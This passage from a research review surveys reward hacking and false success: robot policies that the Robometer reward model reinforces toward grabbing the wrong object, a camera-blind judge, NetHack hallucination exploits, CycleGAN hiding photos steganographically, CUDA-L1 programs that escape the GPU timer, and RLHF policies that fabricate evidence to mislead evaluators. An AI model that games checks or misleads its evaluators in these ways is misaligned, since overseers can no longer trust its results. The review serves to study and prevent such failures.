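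The drawer figures show how this works. Before training, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61. The average over all attempts was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. In most of those the robot made little progress with any drawer. If every attempt scored exactly its group's average, the formula would give these shares:

| Outcome | Score | Before training | 1/β = 1 | 1/β = 2 | Measured after training |
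|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17.2% | 23.2% | 29.7% | 27.4% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.61 | 14.1% | 18.4% | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 68.8% | 58.5% | 47.4% | 47.6% |

For example, at 1/β = 1 the success weight is 0.172 × e^0.64 = 0.326. Dividing it by the total of all three weights, 1.408, gives a success share of 0.232. The strength of 2 was chosen to roughly match the measured drop in other failures, so only the split between the first two rows tests the formula.

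Wrong-object failures become more common in this table even though Robometer scores them slightly below successes. Training reinforces attempts that score above average, and the many attempts that achieved nothing keep the average low enough for these failures to exceed it. Training with a reward model can therefore reinforce a failure even when the model scores successes higher.

Luo and colleagues' more careful calculation weights each attempt by its own score and sets the strength of the weighting from the measured gain in reward. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2, while the average rises across the eight Robometer runs were 10.0 and 10.2. It may have underestimated the rise in wrong-object failures because the formula can only redistribute probability among things the policy already did, whereas real training also creates new behaviour.

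Much stronger training has a different effect, because the average score rises as the useless attempts disappear. Wrong-object failures eventually start to decline if successes score highest, because the successes raise the average above the wrong-object score. If wrong-object failures score highest, they eventually replace the successes. Luo and colleagues saw this replacement in the side experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steered a frozen policy. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A falling success rate would have revealed that problem, but the success rate did not fall under the milder training in the main experiment.

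### A prediction made before training

The rule needs only the initial policy's attempts and their scores, so Luo and colleagues could test it in advance. Their robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the red cube. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores for those two outcomes. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other outcome, so the right comparison was with the overall average score.

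Robometer happened to score stacks from one of the two positions higher. When a nearly red decoy occupied that position, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would increase, and over three training runs they rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. Training on the true signal eliminated wrong stacks.

The researchers also predicted where the problem would not appear. With the two cubes swapped, the same reward model favoured the correct one, and training with Robometer removed every wrong stack and raised success to 88%. In a third arrangement, the decoy was sometimes nearly red and sometimes blue. The researchers again predicted a harmless effect, and wrong stacks again disappeared. The side of the table the cube was on could therefore affect whether training with this reward model produced correct stacks or wrong ones.

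This makes *CriticHack* stronger evidence than most records of reward hacking, which explain a surprise afterward. The rule gave the right direction in nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. The nine studies cover only two tasks, though, and no reward has more than eight repeated runs listed.

### Why the accuracy checks passed

A developer would normally test Robometer on recorded attempts before training with it. One common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Robometer's AUROC on the initial policy's attempts was 0.850, which looks good. It fell to 0.539, little better than chance, when the only failures included were those involving the wrong object.

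The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. Wrong-object failures made up 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%. Against the other 83%, Robometer scored 0.914, so

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76. The useless attempts make the reward model look accurate, and they also lower the average reward, which lets wrong-object failures become more common.

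This qualifies the correlation Lee and colleagues found between reward model accuracy and training results, but doesn't contradict it. They measured how often the trained policy succeeded, and success also rose in the drawer runs. A more accurate reward model may well produce more successes on average, but the correlation doesn't show which failures will occur alongside them.

To find the source of the mistake, Luo and colleagues also changed the instruction and rescored the same frames. When they changed it to "pick up the cup", nearly all the scores fell sharply, so Robometer does use the text. But when they asked for the top drawer, Robometer still gave attempts that had opened the middle drawer a higher average score, 0.75 against 0.60. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake by a smaller margin. Both models had trained on videos with mismatched instructions. Luo and colleagues recommend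 adding mismatches in which the robot performs the right action on a neighbouring object.

### Putting the other objects back

If wrong-object failures spread because they score above average, lowering their score should stop the spread. Luo and colleagues lowered it without labelling any attempts. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its initial position. They kept the robot and the named object where they had ended up, rendered the eight frames again, and gave them to the same Robometer. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer now looked like a robot arm in front of an untouched cabinet.

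Wrong-object failures then averaged 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61. The rule predicted that wrong-object failures would not increase. In training, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the true signal. In the stacking arrangement that had gone badly, success rose from 19% to 82% and no wrong stacks remained. On the physical robot, policies trained in simulation this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies.

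Two further tests rule out simpler explanations. Redrawing the frames without moving anything back did not help. Cancelling the reward whenever another object had moved by more than a millimetre made the drawer policy much worse, because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer. Training less does not avoid the problem either. In the second drawer study, wrong-object failures had already begun to rise by the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training, and they kept rising along with success.

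The repair depends on a simulator that can move objects back and redraw the scene. For a physical robot, Luo and colleagues suggest running the initial policy once, having a person label the videos, and checking whether wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they are compared with. Their own checks used between 120 and 512 attempts, while a training run uses 5,040. Robometer's scores for the hardware videos of the initial policy averaged 0.59 on wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall, so the check would have given a warning.

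Moving the other objects back cannot help when the robot handles the right object but doesn't finish the job. The named object stays where the robot put it, so the judge receives the same misleading picture.

### A cube held below the rim of a tray

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such a failure in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*. A simulated arm had to put a 4 cm cube into a tray with a rim 20 mm above its floor. In some attempts, which they call *hovers*, the arm lowered the cube but kept it hanging in the gripper. The judge was Qwen3.8-27B, a general vision-language model, which answered yes or no after seeing one final image from a low camera in front of the tray.

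In a first, direct test of the judge, the arm held the cube at chosen heights in 40 scenes. The judge accepted none of the 160 hovers above the rim and 148 of the 160 below it.

The published dimensions explain most of this. The camera is 42 cm in front of the tray's centre and 13 cm above the table. A line of sight that just clears the near wall reaches the front of a centred cube about 13 mm above the tray floor, so the wall hides the gap under a cube held 10 mm up. The fingers around the cube remain visible, but the gripper can also be close to the cube just after a proper release. The same judge accepted none of the below-rim hovers when the camera was directly above and all 160 when it was at an oblique angle, so changing the camera does not necessarily improve the judgments.

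An earlier test had missed this weakness. Guan and colleagues had shown nine judges a set of staged successes and failures in which every hover happened to be above the rim, and Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of the failures. They also asked judges separately whether the gripper was still holding the cube. Some judges answered that it was but still approved the attempt, so a hidden gap cannot be the only cause of such mistakes.

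### Fewer failures, and harder ones to see

The main experiment asked what happens to a fixed judge while the policy improves. Here the judge had no influence on training. The policy was a scripted controller with a few adjustable settings, such as where to aim, how low to go and whether to let go. After every 100 attempts, the system kept those that the simulator confirmed as successes and refitted the settings to them. The judge's verdicts went into a log. The researchers compared this policy with an untrained one over 20 paired runs:

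| | Untrained | Trained on true successes |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that ended in a hover (*b*) | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the judge accepted (*c*) | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Attempts that ended in an accepted hover (*m*) | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The false approval rate for hovers rose by 18.9 points, with a 95% interval of 9.7 to 28.1, while the number of accepted hovers fell by more than four fifths. Both can be true because

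*m* = *b* × *c*.

The share of attempts that end in an accepted hover, *m*, is the share that end in a hover times the judge's acceptance rate for hovers. With all runs pooled, the untrained policy produced 1,592 hovers in 10,000 attempts and the judge accepted 497, so *m* = 0.159 × 0.312 = 0.050. The trained policy produced 175 and the judge accepted 86, so *m* = 0.0175 × 0.491 = 0.0086. Hovers became about nine times rarer, which outweighed the 1.6-fold rise in the judge's acceptance rate.

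The trained policy is a good result for someone who wants few undetected failures, but the judge now misses half of the remaining hovers, which is a problem for anyone relying on it to detect them.

The judge did not change, and it accepted hovers at similar heights at similar rates for both policies. It accepted 86% of the untrained policy's below-rim hovers and 90% of the trained policy's. For hovers at or above the rim, the figures were 6% and 5%. Overall acceptance rose mainly because the below-rim share of all hovers grew from 31% to 52%. Applying the untrained policy's acceptance rates to the trained policy's mix of heights gives an overall rate of 0.52 × 0.86 + 0.48 × 0.06 = 0.48, which accounts for almost the whole rise.

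Guan and colleagues offer a plausible reason why low hovers persisted. The controller used the same height setting whether or not it let go of the cube. Successful placements tend to be low, so learning from them lowered the hovers too. Some hovers always remained because the researchers capped the probability of letting go at 98%.

Refitting the settings to all attempts, good and bad, also raised the false approval rate, from 31.1% to 41.4%. More than half of the total rise may therefore come from how the controller fits its settings rather than from selecting successes. A neural policy without the shared height setting might not behave this way. Guan and colleagues showed the effect for only one judge, one task and one camera, using a protocol they had revised after seeing earlier results.

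This comparison doesn't meet the definition of learned false success, because training never rewarded the judge's approval, and it made the failure rarer. It shows that a rising false approval rate doesn't prove that a policy has exploited its evaluator. Ordinary improvement can remove the obvious failures first and leave those that the camera shows poorly.

### When the judge chose the training data

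In separate experiments, Guan and colleagues trained policies on the attempts that a judge accepted. They tested all eight combinations of two judges, two tasks and two cameras, with five runs each. In seven of these combinations, they had found through staged tests a type of failure that the judge often accepted. In six of those seven, judge-trained policies ended with more failures of that type than policies trained on true successes, by 0.6 to 14.0 points.

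The judge was still useful in six of the seven combinations, where blind-spot failures became rarer than before training, though they fell less than with true labels. In the seventh, they rose by 7.8 points. That combination used a smaller judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, which watched the tray task through the low front camera and had accepted all 17 staged examples of a cube lying on the table behind the tray. This result is the closest match in these experiments to the 2017 gripper, because the failure again depends on depth, which a single front view shows badly.

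To find out whether the number or the pattern of the judge's mistakes caused the harm, the researchers repeated the training with shuffled verdicts. In each round, they kept the number of failures the judge had approved but chose at random which failures received those approvals, and they did the same for the successes. The final policy left the cube behind the tray in 15.4% of attempts and succeeded in 75.8% when trained on the judge's original verdicts, compared with 1.2% and 92.8% when trained on the shuffled ones. Wrong approvals teach the policy a particular kind of failure when they are concentrated on that kind, but not when they are scattered over many.

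The interval for the difference was clearly above zero in four of the eight combinations, and the other four were unresolved. The main experiment's setting, with Qwen3.8-27B, the tray and the front camera, was among the unresolved ones. Hovers made up 3.2% of attempts there with training on the judge's verdicts and 3.0% with training on shuffled verdicts. The judge accepted nearly every below-rim hover in the direct test of this setting, but training on its verdicts did not measurably increase hovering.

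Adding a check from a second camera before the judge accepted an attempt raised final success from 75.6% to 94.0% in the worst combination. Across all eight combinations, final success was between 93.8% and 97.4%. Raising the confidence threshold for the same view was riskier. In one combination, the higher threshold rejected about two thirds of the real successes in the staged tests, and the trained policy's success fell from 91.4% to 72.8%.

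*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) proposes another way to give the judge better evidence. Its system has a vision-language model judge only selected frames, avoiding those in which something blocks the view. That should help when at least one frame shows the missing detail. But the wall hides the gap in every frame from the low front camera while the arm holds a centred cube 10 mm above the tray floor.

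## Fixed checks that mistook a sign of success for success

A fixed program can also approve failed attempts. Its author picks a sign that normally accompanies success, such as an item in an inventory or a short running time, and the program tests every attempt for that sign in the same way. Such a check is consistent and easy to run, and anyone with the code can work out exactly what it tests. It fails when a policy can produce the sign without the outcome. Most of the signs in this section seemed like good evidence that the system had done the task, unlike the CoastRunners score, which never measured whether the boat finished the race.

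### A hallucinated Oracle

NetHack is a 1987 game that generates a new dungeon each time it is played. One standard task for learning agents is to find the Oracle, a character who lives deeper than the fifth level. The success detector rewards the agent when a character near it appears to be the Oracle. Before 2023, no method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations, because an untrained agent almost never gets that far and so has no reward to learn from.

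In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) added a second reward for general progress. They had the language model Llama 2 compare pairs of the game's text messages, such as one about a door opening and one about bumping into a wall. They fitted a reward model to its choices, much as Christiano and colleagues had done with human choices, and trained the agent on both rewards. They report that the agent succeeded in about 30% of attempts, while Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40%.

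The researchers inspected the agent's behaviour and found that it almost never went past the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations. The agent killed the mold and ate it. To a hallucinating player, monsters look like other characters, and their appearance keeps changing. The agent stayed near a monster without attacking it until the monster looked like the Oracle, and the detector then marked the task complete.

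A rough calculation shows why waiting worked. If a monster takes one of 400 appearances at random each turn, the chance that it looks like the Oracle at least once in 200 turns is 1 − (399/400)<sup>200</sup>, or about 39%. The numbers are invented, but NetHack does have hundreds of monsters.

Almost all of the recorded successes were false, so the detector's false approval rate for this policy was close to the reported success rate. An agent trained on the task reward alone did not find the trick. Klissarov and colleagues call the problem "misalignment by composition" because each reward led to acceptable behaviour when used alone. In their explanation, the second reward gave the agent new abilities that it could use to exploit the first.

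The researchers also tried a reworded prompt for Llama 2 with almost the same meaning. The agent trained with that version went down the dungeon to look for the Oracle. If the researchers had used only the second wording, they might have concluded that the detector was sound.

The fix was to also require that the agent not be hallucinating when it stands beside the Oracle. The game already displays that status at the bottom of the screen, so the detector required no new measurement. Agents trained on the corrected task still found the Oracle, but less often.

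### Minecraft items that could not be used

A similar gap between having an item and appearing to have it affected an agent that OpenAI trained to play Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and making things from them. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) wanted the agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. They first trained a model to imitate players in about 70,000 hours of online video. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for each item needed along the way. A crafting table earned 1 point, an iron pickaxe 4 and a diamond pickaxe 8.

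Dharna and colleagues, who include a member of the original team, describe a glitch in the game's recipe book. If a player clicks on an item and closes the inventory before the ingredients reach the crafting grid, the item appears in the inventory anyway. This consumes no ingredients, and the player cannot use the item. The game does not count this as crafting, but the reward program counted the item as obtained. The agent learned to collect rewards for these unusable items, including the crafting table, though it needed a real one to make a wooden pickaxe.

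Another version of the agent avoided this problem. Before reinforcement learning, Baker and colleagues had given it extra training on videos with descriptions such as "new world" or "let's play episode 1", in which players gather wood and make their first tools. This early-game model made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the general model and did 5.5 times as much crafting overall. The researchers hypothesize that it was already good enough at the basic steps to benefit from a real table.

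The reward values show how that could work. A phantom table and a real one both earn 1 point immediately, but a real one also gives access to 4 more points for a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe and a furnace. If a policy with a real table goes on to earn those 4 points only 1% of the time, the real table is worth 0.04 points more on average, and it takes more work. If the policy earns them half the time, the difference is 2 points, and training would strongly favour the real table. Iron tools and diamonds add more. Like the formula in the drawer study, the training also penalised the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour, which would have helped to preserve proper crafting.

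After reinforcement learning, the early-game version collected diamonds in almost 20% of attempts and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. A player can mine diamonds only with a working iron pickaxe, so phantom items cannot explain the diamonds collected.

The evidence that phantom crafting held back the general model is weaker. Dharna and colleagues write that this model failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. But Baker and colleagues report that it learned to mine iron ore, which takes a stone pickaxe, and then got stuck at smelting, probably because the starting model was too unlikely to try smelting. Each version had only one training run. Phantom crafting may have slowed the general model without stopping it.

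Dharna and colleagues don't explain how the glitch was found or describe a fix to the reward program. Rewarding crafting events instead of new inventory items would probably have removed the reward for phantom tables.

### Signals and victories from elsewhere

In an older case, the sign of success came from other equipment in the room. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Engineers normally set the timing with a capacitor, but this circuit had to reach 25,000 cycles per second using only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. An evolutionary algorithm built each candidate in real hardware, scored it, and bred new candidates from the best ones, so the score guided the search as a reward guides training.

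For any signal above 60 cycles per second, the score was

*a* + *k* × (*f*<sub>min</sub> / *f*<sub>max</sub>) × (*f*<sub>target</sub> − |*f*<sub>target</sub> − *f*|).

Here *a* is the average strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency, *f*<sub>min</sub> and *f*<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and *k* is a constant. The ratio rewards steadiness, and the last bracket rewards closeness to the target. Layzell included *a* because a network of transistors is very unlikely to start oscillating by chance, and rewarding any output, even noise, gave evolution a starting point.

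Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope, which displays a signal over time, showed that their output was weak and its frequency changed rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, with the metal tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial.

The scoring program missed the drift because it took its 20 measurements over only 2 milliseconds. Suppose a signal drifts evenly from 20,000 to 30,000 cycles per second over a tenth of a second. In 2 milliseconds it moves by only 200 cycles per second, so near the target the steadiness ratio is about 0.99 out of 1. Measurements spread over a longer period would have exposed the drift, but Bird and Layzell don't report trying that.

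Some of the successful oscillators also stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while connected to the oscilloscope, because they used it as a path to ground. An independent check can therefore mislead if the measuring instrument helps produce the result.

Software agents have also earned reward for work that something else did. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers involved, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments that trained agents to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Rewards rose as if the agents were learning to fight, but when the researchers watched them, they saw the agents running out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over, and it was fairly good at fighting. The researchers fixed this by changing what happened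 at the boundary. Foerster's account includes no counts, but it shows that even when a check correctly detects that a team is winning, the reward can go to an agent that didn't do the fighting.

### A photograph hidden in a map

A more elaborate check can fail if the system can pass information through a route its developers didn't consider. CycleGAN, introduced in 2017, learns to translate between two kinds of image without matched pairs. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned a photograph into a map, and a second turned the map back into a photograph.

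During training, a learned model compared the generated images with real ones, and a fixed formula checked how much the reconstruction *G*(*F*(*x*)) differed from the original photograph *x*. The hope was that *G* could rebuild the photograph only from a map that represented the scene through its visible features.

The reconstructions were nearly identical to the originals. In one example, both showed the same pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the intermediate map showed that area as plain grey. Chu and colleagues increased the map's local contrast and found a faint, fine pattern in areas that had looked blank. *F* was storing details of the photograph in tiny changes of colour, and *G* had learned to use them to reconstruct it.

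Such changes can hold a lot of information. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 colour values. Each value can store one bit by being either raised one level out of 256 or left unchanged. That gives about 24 kilobytes, enough for a compressed copy of a small photograph.

Further tests supported this explanation. Random noise with a typical size of about three levels disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. The visible map survives both changes, so *G* must have relied mostly on something else.

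A translator that used only visible features could not have passed the reconstruction check perfectly, because an ordinary map leaves out information needed to rebuild the photograph. Many photographs, with different roofs and trees, correspond to the same map.

This is a borderline case of false success because the maps looked realistic. However, successful reconstruction did not show that they represented the scene properly. The evidence for this case is strong, since the researchers found hidden detail with nearly every photograph and also when they trained on other kinds of image.

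The paper suggests adding a fourth channel to the map, beside the three for colour, where the network could store the extra information openly, but leaves this for later work. The channel would reduce the network's need to hide information, but a good reconstruction still wouldn't prove that the visible map was right. Compressing the map before reconstruction would break this code, although a network trained under compression might learn one that survives it.

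### Programs that outran the timer

To measure a program's speed correctly, a timer has to cover all of the program's work. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write faster programs for graphics processors (GPUs). They used KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that each come with a reference program. A new program had to match the reference program's answers on random inputs. Its reward was based on the reference program's running time divided by its own, so a program that took half as long scored 2.

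A GPU can run several queues of instructions, called streams, at the same time. KernelBench's timer started and stopped on the main stream. The trained model wrote programs that moved work onto new streams, so the timer could stop while the GPU was still calculating. If a task takes 10 milliseconds but the main stream needs only 0.5 milliseconds to hand over the work, the timer shows a 20-fold speedup even though the answer arrives no sooner. The program can still pass the correctness check, because the testing code waits for the whole GPU to finish after stopping the timer.

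Li and colleagues found that 82 of the 250 generated programs ran work on other streams that the timer did not wait for. This produced an apparent 18-fold speedup overall. Instructions in the prompt did not reliably prevent it, so Li and colleagues changed the timing code to make the main stream wait for all the others before the timer stops.

Li and colleagues' training procedure times each program repeatedly for 30 minutes and checks unusually large speedups on a second GPU. More measurements would not have helped, because the timer leaves out the extra streams every time. Similarly, more comparisons through the gripper's single camera would not have helped.

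Users on the code-sharing site GitHub also found that some programs returned an object that stored the inputs and put off the calculation. The calculation ran only when the correctness check compared the answers, after the timer had stopped. Li and colleagues now require the output to be an ordinary block of numbers, already stored in the GPU's memory, before the timer stops.

Other generated programs made the task smaller by changing settings such as the number of inputs processed at once. Some saved an old answer and returned it whenever a new input occupied the same place in memory as the earlier one. That answer was usually wrong, but the correctness check tolerated small differences, and a few programs passed.

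The researchers also limited how much a single very high reward could influence training. In addition to the fixed checks, a second model inspected the program for exploits when rewards jumped. It received the three most similar exploits from a growing database as examples, but the database could only include exploits that had already been caught.

The 82 programs came from the trained model, so the count doesn't show how often the model would have used these tricks before it was trained for speed. The timing error greatly distorted the measured speedup, which averaged 3.12 times for the final system instead of 18. A few very large gains pulled that average above the median of 1.42.

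## Answers and programs that convince people who have little time

Unlike a fixed check, human evaluators can, for example, look up a fact or try a program on an unusual input. But this takes time, and a project that needs thousands of judgements can rarely pay evaluators to spend long on each one. Evaluators in a hurry rely on cues they can check quickly, and a policy can learn to supply those cues.

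### Summaries that copied whole sentences

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the 2017 method of learning from comparisons to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The model summarised news articles in one task and Reddit posts in another. Contract labellers picked the best of four summaries, and the main version for each task used about 60,000 of these choices.

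The trained policies copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news articles and 71% of the time for Reddit posts. Labellers still preferred their summaries to human-written reference summaries for 84% of the articles and 96% of the posts. The even cruder method of copying the first three sentences beat the trained policy on 60% of articles and 55% of posts.

Copying did make the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each task and found that 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit summaries made only statements that the source supported. Before this training, only 6 of GPT-2's 30 summaries on each task did. The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but the instructions didn't mention copying. GPT-2 already copied occasionally before the training, and those summaries were accurate, so training reinforced the habit.

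The formula from the drawer study shows how a modest preference for copied summaries can turn into nearly uniform copying. It applies here because Ziegler and colleagues also penalised the policy for moving away from its starting point. They scaled the reward so that the original model's summaries had a standard deviation of 1, and for news articles they set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.1. As an invented example, suppose that copied summaries scored half a point higher than others and that the original model copied 10% of the time. At the optimum, training would multiply the odds of copying by e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148, so the policy would copy 94% of the time.

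Accuracy doesn't explain why labellers preferred copies to human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had judged something other than the quality the researchers intended. Checking whether a sentence appears in the article is very easy, so a labeller who mainly checks for copying can work fast. The researchers missed this partly because labels arrived continuously during training. By the time the labelling company identified a poor worker, some of that person's choices could already have gone into the reward model.

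This is a borderline case of false success, because the summaries were readable and mostly true, and nobody had told the labellers that copying was a fault. The explanation about quick checks is a guess that the researchers did not test. They warned that it is "perilous" to have the same group of people train a policy and then evaluate it, because training rewards the policy for exploiting quirks in how they label.

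*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), about later work on summaries of Reddit posts, reports much closer contact with labellers. The researchers paid labellers to complete a training stage and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. They also discussed difficult comparisons with the labellers in a chat room and on video calls. This should expose simple shortcuts, but agreeing with the researchers only helps where the researchers can judge correctly.

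### Three rewards and two tasks

To find out whether training makes wrong answers more convincing, researchers need tasks with known answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two such tasks and had people judge the results before and after training. They distinguish three rewards:

- *R*\* is the reward that developers really want the policy to earn, here for a correct answer or program.
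- *R*<sup>human</sup> is the verdict of an individual person with limited time.
- *R*<sup>train</sup> is a cheap automatic substitute for that person, and the only one of the three that the policy trains on.

They hypothesized that a policy can learn to exploit flaws in *R*<sup>train</sup>, and that the same tricks will then work on people because *R*<sup>train</sup> imitates people's judgements. This is harder than exploiting a reward model alone, because what the policy learns must carry over to the people who judge it at the end, and it gets no feedback from them.

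The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,800 words). Groups of three to five people working without a time limit had established the correct answers. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question: the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. The policy, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, had to choose an option and argue for it.

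They trained this policy in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. The first, which they call task-specific, learned from human judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions, collected for an earlier study of debate. The second, which they call general, learned from data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models.

The programming task used APPS, a collection of problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test runs the program on one input and checks the output, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how their evaluators tested programs. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided large numbers and complicated strings. A program therefore received a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest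 tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise.

This crude reward, based on two easy tests, predicted the evaluators' verdicts better than true correctness did. Its correlation with the verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one evaluator and another. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

### The people and their time limits

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the reading answers and kept 35 after a trial. They dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who simply agreed with the model. To judge the programs, they hired 20 students with Python experience and kept 10.

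Reading evaluators had three minutes with the question, both options, the passage and the policy's argument. An average passage would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so they could look for a quotation or skim a few paragraphs but could not read all of it. Programming evaluators had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

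The researchers sampled 250 questions from each task. They did not tell evaluators whether an answer came from the policy before or after training, and no evaluator judged the same question twice. Evaluators stated how confident they were that the answer was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval.

| Training reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
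|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. In the first, the evaluators' final error rate was 58.5%, worse than the roughly 50% expected from random guessing.

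The evaluators put in as much effort after training as before. The reading group used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's work (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the reading evaluators and for 90% of the programmers, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people. The programming result is the weakest statistically, with ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

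In the experiments with a cube and a tray, a judge's false approval rate rose because training had removed the obvious failures and left the subtle ones. To guard against this effect, Wen and colleagues calculated the rate only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Their sampling method implies about 100 such questions in each setting. If each answer received one verdict, the margin of error on each increase would be about 13 percentage points, so all three increases look real but their exact sizes are uncertain.

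### An alien at the doctor's

One reading question asks why a doctor could examine Parks, an alien living on Earth, without becoming suspicious. The options are that his disguise was too good or that his people have almost the same anatomy as humans. The second is correct, but the policy chose the first both before and after training.

Both arguments included a quotation in which the doctor calls Parks a fine specimen of a healthy human being. Before training, the quotation ended with "You're a human being at all", and the evaluator objected that the evidence didn't support the answer. After training, Parks described the scene in the quotation, with the doctor patting him on the back and telling him he has nothing to worry about. The argument also included the claim that Parks's own mother would not recognise him. Another evaluator approved this version because the evidence "directly states"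 that the disguise was so good.

Wen and colleagues give both arguments as examples of fabricated evidence. Even if the scene were genuine, it would support the other option, because a doctor who examines an alien and finds a healthy human body has learned about its anatomy. A reader with time to think might notice this. The trained policy's argument is no stronger, but it lacks the garbled sentence that exposed the first one.

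In other examples, the untrained policy sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, while the trained policy argued consistently for its choice. The trained policy's logical errors were also harder to spot. Wen and colleagues selected these examples to illustrate their findings, so the examples don't show how common each change was.

### A program that passed every test its evaluator wrote

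One programming problem gives a line of text in which underscores separate the words and some words are in parentheses. The program must print the length of the longest word outside the parentheses and the number of words inside them.

The trained policy's program goes through the line one character at a time and keeps track of the current word's length. When it reaches an underscore, it updates the longest length, even if the word was inside parentheses. It adds to the count of words inside only when it reaches a parenthesis, so it misses any word that ends with an underscore. Two made-up inputs show the effect:

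| Input | Correct output | Program's output |
|---|---|---|
| `_hello_(there)_` | 5 and 1 | 5 and 1 |
| `_hi_(one_two)_` | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1 |

The program gets the first line right because the parentheses contain a single word, and a person might well try an example like that first. The evaluator in the study wrote four tests, saw the program pass them all, and was fully confident that it was correct. But it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. At that rate, it would pass four tests drawn at random from a large set about 0.5% of the time (0.268<sup>4</sup>). People don't choose tests at random, though, and the training reward favoured programs that handle simple inputs.

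The trained policy's incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. For another problem, the untrained policy put its mistake in a short, clearly named function, where a person could easily find it. The trained policy wrote nested loops, so the evaluator relied on tests instead, which the program passed.

However, some of the trained policy's wrong programs were closer to being right. The paper compares programs from before and after training on four problems. The trained program passed more of the benchmark's tests on two of them, including the word-counting problem, where the earlier program had passed none. It passed fewer on the other two. Partial improvement may therefore explain some of the rise in false approval for programs, but it can't explain the cases where a worse program looked better.

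### A policy trained on correct answers

To test whether the choice of reward mattered, Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on *R*\*. The reading policy earned reward only for choosing the correct option, and the programming policy only for passing all the tests. People then judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The false approval rate increased much less than it had under *R*<sup>train</sup>. On the reading task, the reward did not depend on the argument, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better.

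This comparison supports the view that *R*<sup>train</sup>, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused most of the rise in false approval. But for the reading task, training on *R*\* changes two things at once by rewarding correct choices and removing any reward for persuasion. A reward based on both the correctness of the answer and the honesty of the argument would have been a more useful comparison for someone who needs readable explanations.

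### The story that the reward model never received

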